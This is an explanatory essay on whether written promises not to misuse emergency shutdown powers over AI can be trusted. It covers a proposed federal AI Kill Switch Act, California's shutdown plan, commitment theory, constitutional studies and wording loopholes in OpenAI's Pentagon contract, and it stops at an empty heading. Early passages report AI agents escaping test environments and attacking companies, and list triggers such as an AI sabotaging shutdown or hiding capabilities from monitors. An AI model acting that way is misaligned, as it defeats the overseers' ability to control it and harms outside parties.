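# Can written promises not to misuse emergency powers over AI be trusted?

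## Emergency powers over AI and the promises attached to them

Emergency powers over artificial intelligence are legal powers to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system quickly, with fewer checks than usual, once an official finds that an emergency exists. Demand for them grew in 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves) from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). By late November, a bill for a federal shutdown power was before Congress, and the governor of California had published a plan for a state one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had listed the lack of a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law.

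Any of these powers could be used against the wrong people. Suppose a minister can order an AI company to cut off its users, and an opposition party runs its campaign on that company's system. The minister signs a statement that the government will never use this power against political opponents. Or suppose the company itself can cut off users, and publishes a policy against doing so to customers for competing with it or criticising it. Should the opposition party or the competitor rely on the promise?

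These promises are written assurances, whether in a press statement or a constitution, that emergency powers over AI will not be misused. Misuse means using the power to weaken a political opponent, a critic, a commercial competitor or a rival state, instead of to meet the danger for which the power exists. It is hard to prove because it depends on the official's purpose, and an order to suspend an AI system reads the same whether the official who signed it feared a cyberattack or poor poll results.

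### Three kinds of control power

A control power is the legal or technical ability to restrict, suspend, shut down or take over an AI system or somebody's access to it. The most direct kind is a government order to the developer. The U.S. Commerce Department used such an order in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

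A government can also bar a company from government contracts. The AI system keeps running, but the company loses a customer, possibly a very large one. In the United States, the federal government can designate a company a supply-chain risk even if no AI has gone rogue and no one has ordered a shutdown. The Governor of California (2026) prepared for abuse of that power in a 30 March executive order on how the state buys AI. The order tells the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation. If the officer finds it improper, two state agencies must issue guidance so that California's departments can easily keep buying from the company.

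A company that runs a model on servers it controls can also refuse requests from any account without government approval. Government orders depend on this same ability. Anadolu Agency explained when the federal bill appeared that Homeland Security would get no access to developers' servers and no universal off switch, and that the company would carry out the order. A promise from only the government or only the company is therefore not enough, because the company can cut off a customer for its own reasons and must obey a binding government order even if it has promised not to cut the customer off.

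### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The 13 July draft posted by Lieu's office would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm.

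A covered AI system must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US market prices for cloud computing. A covered company must operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary would update both definitions by rule, weighing factors such as national security, the burden on small businesses and anything else "the Secretary determines relevant". The Secretary would therefore hold the power and also have a large say in who is subject to it.

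Covered companies would have to keep the technical means to stop the system from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

A covered incident is the trigger for an emergency order, and the bill has four sorts:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
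- the system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All four must happen outside structured testing, and only one has a threshold of harm. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over AI systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", and the bill's examples of lost control are serious, such as a system that obtains its own model weights (the learned numbers that make it work) without permission. But the definition isn't limited to those examples. Read literally, it includes any covered system that pursues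 an unintended goal in ordinary use, and AI systems do that in small ways fairly often. A Secretary who wanted a reason to use the power might therefore find one easily.

The Secretary can issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred. Neither official has a veto. The stated limit on an emergency order is that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a Secretary who thought a shutdown proportionate could start with one. News accounts describe a graduated response that starts with slower service or less computing power and ends with a full shutdown, but the bill lists those steps among the things the Secretary must consider when writing the general rules.

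The order can also be very narrow, and a narrow order is the greater danger to a political opponent. The Secretary can order the suspension of a single account that the company "or the Secretary" identifies as posing a risk, even if the risk is only that the user will break the law or the company's terms of service. A real incident could therefore be used to silence a critic in a few steps. A covered system misbehaves somewhere, the Secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred, and the order that follows includes a list of accounts. Proportionality ought to prevent this if the accounts had nothing to do with the incident, but the bill lets only the company make that argument to a court. The company must notify affected users as far as practicable, but the bill gives those users no appeal.

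The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company may also petition the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Most companies would obey an order first and challenge it in court afterwards, because the penalties are large. The bill sets civil penalties of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The Secretary assesses them after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At $20 million a day, a company that earns $500 million a year from its system would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days. The bill sets no penalty for an official who issues an order in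 bad faith.

No clause in the bill bars the Secretary from using an order to hurt a critic, an opposing party or a favoured company's competitor. The bill has no expiry date, and the orders have no time limit. A company could argue that an order which outlives the danger is no longer proportionate, but it has only 60 days from the date of the order to go to court. If the danger passes on day 90, the company has no way under the bill to challenge the order in court.

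The bill does require the Secretary to report to Congress on each order, including the finding behind it, the actions ordered and the company concerned. This is a real but weak check, because the bill doesn't specify how many days the Secretary has to report, and the Secretary writes the report. Journalists would have difficulty getting the underlying record, because the bill exempts non-public information that companies submit from federal and state freedom-of-information laws.

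Critics saw the danger immediately. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called a mandated kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The magazine also noted that backers of a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" abandoned it partly because of fears for free speech. Thierer does not describe how the abuse would happen, and most of his case concerns innovation and whether the power would work at all. The account-level orders are one way the abuse could happen. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. He may well be right, but that doesn't affect whom a Secretary would choose to shut down.

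On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January. The same article noted that the bill may not cover the incident that prompted it, the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, because the attack began inside an OpenAI test and the bill excludes incidents in testing. If Congress closes that gap, the Secretary will have more occasions to act, and the bill's failure to address motive will matter more.

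### California's proposal

California's plan has more of the limits that the federal bill lacks. Two years after vetoing a bill with a kill-switch requirement, Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September 2026, directing state agencies to study one. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed in November. Newsom's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presented it as a plan for mandatory standards, independent testing and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

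UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that state officials could issue an order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but the order would stand in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger passed. After every order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate, draw lessons and update the state's safety guidance.

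The developer would also get the first chance to act. The shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that it would also apply when a company is unable to act, and that full shutdown is a last resort. The federal bill has no such condition, so a Secretary could give orders to a company already dealing with the problem.

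On most points, a critic of the government would be safer under California's plan. A Secretary could act on an unintended goal that hurt nobody, while a California official would need compelling evidence of something close to disaster. The federal plan compares better on timing, because its finding concerns an event that has already happened, and a court can examine the logs to decide whether it did. California's finding is partly a forecast, and judges tend to be wary of second-guessing officials about future dangers. If the catastrophe never comes, the official can say that the order prevented it.

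Rescinding emergency measures once the danger has passed has a similar weakness. Somebody must decide that it has passed, and an official who wants a rival's system offline has a motive to decide that it hasn't. The conditions that these accounts describe limit when and how forcefully the state may act, but none of them concerns its motives.

The plan is not yet binding, because California's legislature would first have to create this shutdown authority. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Al Bayan reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them on it.

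### Who can take the promise back

If Congress or California adopted one of these powers and the holder then promised not to misuse it, the first thing to find out would be who can revoke the promise. The table lists the forms a promise can take, roughly from easiest to hardest to revoke.

| Form of assurance | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|
| Statement | The person who made it, at any time |
| Company policy | The company's management or board |
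| Executive order | The president or governor in office, alone |
| Contract | Both parties together; one party alone where the contract allows it |
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the executive's signature |
| Treaty | Any one state by leaving, often after notice; a rewrite needs the other parties |
| Constitution | In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states |

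Executive orders are less binding than they look. A president who promises in an executive order not to misuse a presidential power can revoke that promise by signing another order. California's order protecting companies from improper federal designations helps them now, but Becerra could withdraw it on his first day in office. Even while such orders are in force, outsiders often cannot enforce them. The Governor of California ended the September order with a standard clause under which it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state or its officers.

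A treaty that one person can abandon may protect a rival state less than an ordinary statute would. No state can rewrite a treaty alone, but many treaties let a state leave after a period of notice, and American presidents have left several without a vote in Congress.

Even a ban written into statute can be weakened if an official controls its definitions. If Congress added a ban on political use to the U.S. House of Representatives bill but let the Secretary define "political" by rule each year, the Secretary could not repeal the ban but could narrow the definition until it prohibited very little.

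### How an assurance fails, and how to test a safeguard

Open revocation is one of four ways an assurance can fail. An example of an assurance is a promise that Homeland Security will not use shutdown orders against political campaigns.

- Concealed breach: the holder does what the assurance forbids and hides it. An official telephones the AI company, the campaign's account stops working, and the log records a technical fault.
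- Reinterpretation: the holder keeps the words and changes what people take them to mean. The department's lawyers decide that an advocacy group which attacks the government is a security risk and not a campaign.
- Amendment: the holder withdraws or rewrites the assurance by a procedure open to it. A new Secretary cancels the promise on Monday and signs the order on Tuesday.
- Substitution: the holder reaches the same result through a power that the assurance does not mention. The department issues no order, and the government threatens the campaign's AI supplier with a supply-chain-risk designation until the supplier drops the campaign.

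A move up the table helps mainly against amendment. A constitutional ban is far harder to repeal than a press statement, but an official can breach it in secret just as easily, and a ban on shutdown orders in any form leaves the supply-chain designation untouched. For the other failures the opposition party needs something besides the promise, a safeguard that still works when the holder of the power has stopped cooperating. Four questions make up a survival test for any such safeguard:

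- Will the people who run it learn of the breach? A congressional committee that depends on the Secretary's own report may never hear about the telephone call.
- Can they act without the violator's consent? A judge can overrule the Secretary, whereas a request for reconsideration asks the Secretary to agree.
- Can the violator disable it? A governor who can dismiss an inspector can end the inspection.
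- Can it undo the harm? A court can restore a campaign's account in December, but it cannot rerun the November election.

The federal bill's safeguards meet this test only in part. Reconsideration fails on the second question because the Secretary reviews his or her own order. Review by the D.C. Circuit does much better on the second and third questions, because federal judges hold office for life and the Secretary cannot remove them. It is weaker on the first, because the judges will hear of a misused order only if the company sues, and a company with government contracts to protect may prefer losing one customer to suing. An off-the-record request would leave the court no order to review.

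California's inquiry after each shutdown could partly fill this gap because it would begin without anybody having to sue, but the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would conduct it. If the governor's officials had ordered the shutdown to hurt a rival, the investigators would answer to the same governor.

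## What makes a promise bind the one who holds the power

A Secretary of Homeland Security who promises in a quiet year never to use shutdown orders against political opponents gives up very little, since she has no reason to want such an order. The promise is tested later, perhaps when a dangerous AI incident and a close election fall in the same month. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, in which people make promises when keeping them is easy but have to keep them when they would gain more by breaking them. The opposition party can foresee this, so it may doubt the promise even if the Secretary means it.

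### The commitment condition

Assume for now that the Secretary cares only about what she stands to gain and lose. She keeps the promise if

*gain from misuse ≤ chance of detection × loss if detected*

An official who misuses emergency powers gains something she values, such as a better chance that her party wins. If somebody catches her, she could be dismissed, prosecuted or lose her reputation. Catching her includes proving that she signed the order to hurt an opponent.

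A crisis can lead a power holder to break a promise she has kept for years. In an invented example, breaking the promise in calm times would gain her 20, with a 0.5 chance of detection and a loss of 100 if she is caught. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is more than the gain, so she keeps her word. In a crisis, the gain rises to 60, the chance of detection falls to 0.3 and the loss falls to 80. Her expected loss is then 0.3 × 80 = 24, which is less than the gain, so she breaks the promise.

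In a crisis, the gain rises because more is at stake. Detection gets harder because officials act quickly and in secret, and because a real incident gives the Secretary an innocent explanation for almost any order. The loss shrinks because frightened voters forgive more. In this example, the higher gain alone would have been enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile, since 60 exceeds even the calm-time expected loss of 50. A clean record from calm years is therefore weak evidence of how the Secretary would act in a crisis, because she has resisted a gain of 20 but has not yet been offered 60.

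Safeguards work by changing one of the three terms. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the other two fixed, for the Secretary to keep her promise in the crisis.

| Safeguard | Term it changes | Change needed in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, or logs that she cannot alter | Chance of detection | From 0.3 to 0.75 |
| Removal from office, prosecution or damages | Loss if detected | From 80 to 200 |
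| An early expiry date, or a court that quickly restores the account | Gain | From 60 to 24 |
| A second person who must agree to the order | Gain, because a blocked order achieves nothing | Block at least 60% of attempts |

Two smaller changes together, a detection chance of 0.5 and a loss of 120, would also be just enough. But if the Secretary can dismiss the inspector who raised the chance of detection to 0.75, the chance drops back to 0.3.

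Raising the penalty seems the easiest fix, since a legislature can do it with one line of text, but it can also discourage honest orders. Suppose investigators wrongly blame an honest Secretary one time in ten. With a penalty of 200, she faces an expected loss of 20 on every honest order and may hesitate during a real attack. Better detection avoids this problem if it also makes investigators more accurate.

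Many officials would keep a promise even when they would gain more by breaking it, because they think breaking it is wrong. The condition leaves them out because an opposition party can't easily identify them in advance. AI developers face the same calculation, since breaking a promise could win them a rival's market share but, among other losses, drive away worried customers.

### The successor who never promised

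The condition applies to somebody who made a promise, and the next Secretary may not have made one. Suppose that 70 of the 100 points of loss in calm times come from public anger at a broken promise and the other 30 from legal penalties. A successor who never made the promise risks only those 30 points. His expected loss is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which is less than the gain of 20, so he misuses the power even in calm times.

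If the proportions were reversed, the successor would risk 70 and his expected loss would be 35, enough to stop him. Legal penalties bind whoever holds the office, but a reputation for honesty leaves with the person who earned it. Promises also bind an official less in her last months, because voters cannot remove her and she may care less about being believed next year.

### Why writing it down is not enough

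James Madison, one of the main framers of the United States Constitution, doubted that words alone could hold a government to its limits. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), he used evidence from two states to question whether it was enough to define each branch's powers precisely and trust to "these parchment barriers".

Virginia's constitution declared that the legislature, executive and courts must stay separate. But members of the other two branches depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs as well. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that legislators had decided many disputes that belonged to the courts and routinely directed the executive. In Pennsylvania, a council of censors, whose duties included checking for violations of the constitution, examined the record in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed a great number of laws without first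 printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed.

Madison worried mainly about legislatures and treated Pennsylvania's executive more gently. He conceded that it had often broken the constitution, but said that the war had forced many of the breaches, or that Congress or the commander-in-chief had recommended them. That excuse is worrying for emergency powers over AI, because the executive broke its written limits most readily in an emergency, and even a critic as alert as Madison was inclined to forgive it. Both the lower chance of proving misuse and the smaller loss in the crisis example depend on that kind of forgiveness.

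Two states are a small sample, and Madison chose them to support an argument. His remedy, set out three essays later, was to give the people in each branch the means and the personal motive to resist the others. For example, a judge can more easily resist a legislature that cannot cut the judge's salary.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives a more general account of how people bind themselves. Schelling observed that a person can gain from having fewer options, because others will then believe what he says he will do. One of his examples is a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence and may be sincere, but he will have good reason to talk once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something shameful, or commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper.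 The kidnapper can then believe the promise, because he can punish the victim for breaking it by exposing him.

Schelling made the same point about companies. The law gives a corporation the right to sue and also the "right" to be sued, which helps the corporation because nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it otherwise. Governments often decline this right, as California's governor did in the September order on AI. A governor who wanted rivals to believe a promise about shutdown orders would let them sue and collect damages if they won.

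### England after 1688

The best-known historical case concerns debt. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) asked why people refused to lend to England's kings early in the seventeenth century but lent the English government enormous sums at the end of the century.

The Stuart kings broke their financial promises routinely. In 1617 James I borrowed just under £100,000 in London at 10 per cent for one year. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They got their money back in 1628, under his son, Charles I. James also offered the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

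In 1624 Parliament passed a statute against selling monopolies over existing trades, but the English Crown found ways around it. The king paid the judges and could dismiss them, and two chief justices lost their posts after ruling against the Crown. If a common-law court still ruled against him, he could usually win in the Star Chamber, a royal court that combined executive, legislative and judicial powers.

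North and Weingast explain that reputation fails to make a ruler keep his promises when his survival is at stake. A king who wants to borrow again next year has a reason to repay this year, but a king who may lose his throne in a war this summer cares little about the interest rate he will pay in five years. An official who expects to lose power at the next election, and perhaps to face prosecution afterwards, is in a similar position.

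After the revolution of 1688 removed James II, Parliament changed every term of the commitment condition:

- It voted the Crown enough tax revenue to live on, which reduced the gain from seizing money.
- It won the right to audit spending, which raised the chance of detection.
- It had helped to depose one king, and an earlier Parliament's side had beheaded another, so the new king William III had reason to fear the loss.
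- It required its own consent before the Crown could alter the terms of a loan, and it protected judges from dismissal at the king's pleasure.

According to North and Weingast, the requirement of Parliament's consent mattered most because many of its members represented the people whose wealth was at risk. The king could still act in a crisis, but he now needed Parliament to agree.

Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, during a war with France that would once have led to forced loans. The government paid 14 per cent on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of that decade, and 3 per cent in the 1730s. Borrowers usually pay higher rates as they borrow more, so falling rates alongside rising debt suggest that lenders had come to trust the government.

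Other scholars doubt that the constitution deserves as much credit. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), studied returns on English land and other private assets from 1540 to 1800 and found no break around 1688, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades afterward and moved with wars. North and Weingast themselves concede that the common law might eventually have restrained the Stuarts. They also report that Charles II's government had raised over a million pounds before it stopped payments in 1672, so lenders had not shunned the Crown altogether.

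These objections weaken the claim that 1688 suddenly made English property safe. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that lenders trusted a government that could not default without their representatives' consent. But heavier taxation and the demands of war also explain some of the growth in debt.

In *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003), David Stasavage found that the British government borrowed more cheaply when Parliament was controlled by the Whigs, who had closer ties to its creditors than the Tories did. If he is right, Parliament's veto protected lenders only while their allies controlled Parliament. People without allies there had less protection. In 1689 the same Parliament that had constrained the king let him detain suspected traitors without the usual right to a court review of their detention. A legislature's veto over AI shutdown orders might therefore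 do little for an opposition party if the president's party controls the legislature.

### The case for a clear public promise

Written promises can still have value, and Weingast later gave the best argument for them. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), he modelled a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. The groups can stop him if they resist together, but each group loses something by resisting, and resistance fails if only one group tries it. The ruler can therefore take from one group, share the proceeds with the other and stay in power.

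Weingast's model has several stable outcomes. In one, each group expects the other not to resist, so neither does, and the ruler can abuse either. In another, both groups would resist an abuse of either, so the ruler abuses neither. The groups may fail to reach the second outcome simply because they disagree about what counts as an abuse. A written constitution can solve that by setting a limit that both groups recognise. South Korean legislators and protesters put up this kind of joint resistance when their president declared martial law in December 2024.

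On this view, a promise binds through the people who read it, even if no court will enforce it, so its wording matters a great deal. Voters from both parties could recognise a breach of a promise that the Secretary will never suspend a registered candidate's account during a campaign, but they would argue for weeks about whether a suspension was "proportionate". *Constitutions Unentrenched* (Versteeg and Zackin, 2016) describes constitutions whose drafters tried to limit officials' discretion with highly specific texts, which they kept updating as circumstances changed. Specific wording makes reinterpretation harder, but a government may also find it easy to amend a text that is easily updated.

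A clear line still works only if people see the breach, so it doesn't protect against an unrecorded telephone call to an AI company. It also requires the group that wasn't harmed to take a risk for the group that was. The ruling party's supporters may see the breach and stay at home if they are pleased that the opposition has lost its AI system.

James Fearon's work on audience costs offers another reason to take public promises seriously. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), he argued that a leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down loses support at home, because voters dislike leaders who don't follow through. That risk makes the threat more believable. Fearon was writing about international crises, but a president who tells the whole country that she will never use AI shutdowns against opponents also gives voters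 something to hold against her, so she has more to lose by breaking her promise than if she had made it privately.

How much an official loses by breaking a written promise depends on the excuses available. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this with American survey respondents in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Respondents judged a fictional president much less harshly for abandoning a threat if he said that new information had changed his mind. An official with emergency powers will nearly always have new information to cite, and much of it may be secret.

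### What happened when governments made promises in constitutions

Constitutions allow a rough test of this, because most countries have made written promises to their citizens and some have kept them far better than others. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared what each country's constitution said about 15 rights with measures of what its government did. They grouped the rights into personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. Their main source on government conduct covered 1981 to 2010.

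Countries scored worst if they promised many rights and violated them. Law wrote in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (I-CONnect, 2012) that Sudan came last, just behind Zimbabwe. Uganda, despite a bad record, was not among the worst 25. A government that promised little could score fairly well however it behaved, so the scores measure hypocrisy more than repression. They show that written promises often fail, but not whether Sudan's government would have behaved worse without them.

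Answering that question requires comparing similar countries with and without the promise, because a simple comparison misleads. Summary, Judgment's *Three trends in constitutional rights protection* reports that countries with fewer constitutional rights protect rights better on average, but this may only be because young countries with poor records tend to write long lists of rights that they hope to honour one day. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, a study of six political rights, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tried to correct for such differences by estimating which countries were inclined to adopt constitutional rights.

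For *How constitutional rights matter*, Chilton and Versteeg (2020) combined global statistics with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, they report no association between constitutional protection and better outcomes for free speech, the ban on torture, freedom of movement, or the rights to education and healthcare. They did find an association for the right to form trade unions, the right to form political parties and freedom of religion.

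Their explanation is that people exercise the second set of rights through organisations. A union has members who notice when the government harasses one of them, money for lawyers and the ability to strike. Parties and churches have similar resources. The police may torture a person in a cell without anyone else knowing, and a lone critic may have nobody willing to make trouble on his behalf. Organisations raise both the chance that a violation is detected and the government's loss if it is, and they don't need the government's permission to do so.

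The same difference would probably appear with AI shutdown orders. An opposition party that lost its AI system a month before an election would notice within minutes, hold a press conference and hire lawyers. A blogger who lost access might assume his account had a technical fault. Since the *AI Kill Switch Act* gives individual users no appeal, a right for parties, unions and press associations to sue on their members' behalf could help the blogger more than a more reassuring promise would.

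These findings have limits. Arthur Dyevre's review *Empirical constitutional studies* praises the 2020 book but notes that human rights violations are hard to count and their causes hard to isolate. Governments can hide torture more easily than a ban on a political party, so the data may be less reliable for the rights that seemed not to work. The studies also tested broad rights against whole governments, and a narrow promise about one power may be easier to police.

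More promises may not help either. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that extra rights give governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike. They draw on a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, data on many countries from 1946 to 2018 and a case study. A Secretary who has promised to protect the public, the economy, children and free political debate can break her promise on debate and say that she did it to protect the public.

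Penalties look more useful. *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, an article covering 175 countries from 1900 to 2020, reports better compliance with constitutions that allow a head of state or government to be removed for violating them. This fits the commitment condition, though countries that adopt such a rule may already have more law-abiding governments.

Even well-organised groups cannot stop a government that is determined enough. Chilton and Versteeg compare the rights that organisations defend to speed bumps, which slow repression without ending it. For a party facing an order in October, a five-week delay could be enough to get through the election.

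## How wording leaves room for the forbidden use

A lawyer who wants to free an official from a written promise can look for a word with a second meaning, or for another power that the promise doesn't mention. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US military contains several words with second meanings, such as "lawful" and "intentionally". The contract governs how the military may use AI, not when officials may shut it down, but anybody drafting a promise about shutdown orders would be tempted to use the same words. OpenAI published enough of the text for outsiders to test it for these loopholes.

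### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the deal hours after publicly backing Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon's demands. The government had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI said it had won limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic, so critics wanted to know how the wording differed.

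OpenAI published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The basic clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". How much this limits the department depends on who decides what is lawful, and in the first instance that is the department's own lawyers. As Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys smartphone location data in bulk and doesn't believe it needs a warrant. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that tracking a person's location electronically required one. Laperruque (2026) writes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking the purchases constitutional, and that no independent court has ruled on them.

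The February text banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", but only "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment and a list of surveillance laws and directives. Transformer found three ways around the ban. Monitoring with almost any constraint would not be "unconstrained". Data that a broker sells openly may not count as "private". And the closing words tie the ban to the same laws under which the government already buys that data.

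The weapons clause has a similar loophole. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy.

OpenAI's employees publicly questioned the deal, and some customers cancelled their accounts, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. On 2 March the company published two more sentences. In the first, which opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies,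 such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the service. A day later, sources said the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026).

The new sentences are better than the old one, mainly because they mention purchased data. But they contain three phrases that a determined lawyer could cite to defend the forbidden use.

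"Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban adds to the limits set by law, or that it forbids only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI would have a decent argument against the second reading in court, because judges dislike readings that make a clause redundant, and the contract already limited the department to lawful purposes. But the department could reply that the parties added the March language to make an existing limit explicit, not to create another one.

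A promise not to do something "intentionally" doesn't cover whatever the department can call incidental. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only one user in a hundred was American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them.

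"The Department understands" records one side's view of the ban, whereas "this limitation prohibits" would have stated the ban itself. A court would probably still hold the department to an understanding it had put in writing. But the phrase gives a future general counsel room to argue for a narrower reading, especially if he can say that the department always understood "tracking" in a technical sense.

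### One query, read two ways

Suppose an Army unit guards a federal courthouse, and the department buys location data from ordinary phone apps. An analyst asks OpenAI's model to list every phone within two blocks of the courthouse during Saturday's protest and find where each one spent the night. The result is a list of protesters' homes. The table shows how the contract's wording applies to that request.

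| Words in the contract | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes" | Tracing phones without a warrant is unconstitutional, even with purchased data | The data was for sale, so nobody needs a warrant |
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | The ban adds to the law | The ban covers only what the law already forbids |
| "intentionally", "deliberate" | The analyst set out to find the protesters | The analyst set out to find threats to the courthouse, and protesters' data came with it |
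| "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" | Following a phone home is tracking | The department already had the data, and a single search tracks nobody |
| "personal or identifiable information" | A phone's overnight location identifies its owner | The file contains device numbers and no names |
| "the Department understands" | The department has conceded the point | The department has described its view in March 2026, which may change |

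The loose reading of "surveillance" is close to the government's long-standing position. Laperruque explains that the government counts only the collection of communications as surveillance, so by its definition, officials are not surveilling Americans when they search for them in what has already been collected. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" might also require watching somebody over time, which would exclude a one-off question.

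Unless a court found the search illegal in itself, OpenAI would have to win three arguments: that the ban goes beyond existing law, that the search was deliberate, and that it amounted to tracking or surveillance. The department would need to win only one. If OpenAI had an 80 per cent chance on each, and the three were independent, its chance of winning all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, because a judge who rejected one strained reading would be more likely to reject the next, but a clause whose terms each look fairly safe can still be unreliable as a whole.

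The strict reading is better for this query. An analyst who asks for the people at a protest can hardly claim to have found them by accident. A vaguer request would be harder to challenge. If the analyst asked the model to rank every phone in the city by the risk it posed to federal buildings, and attendance at protests raised the score, protesters would rank near the top even though nobody had asked for them.

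The February text also bans domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the Army's role in policing) and other laws allow it. The department could argue that guarding a building isn't law enforcement.

### OpenAI's replies

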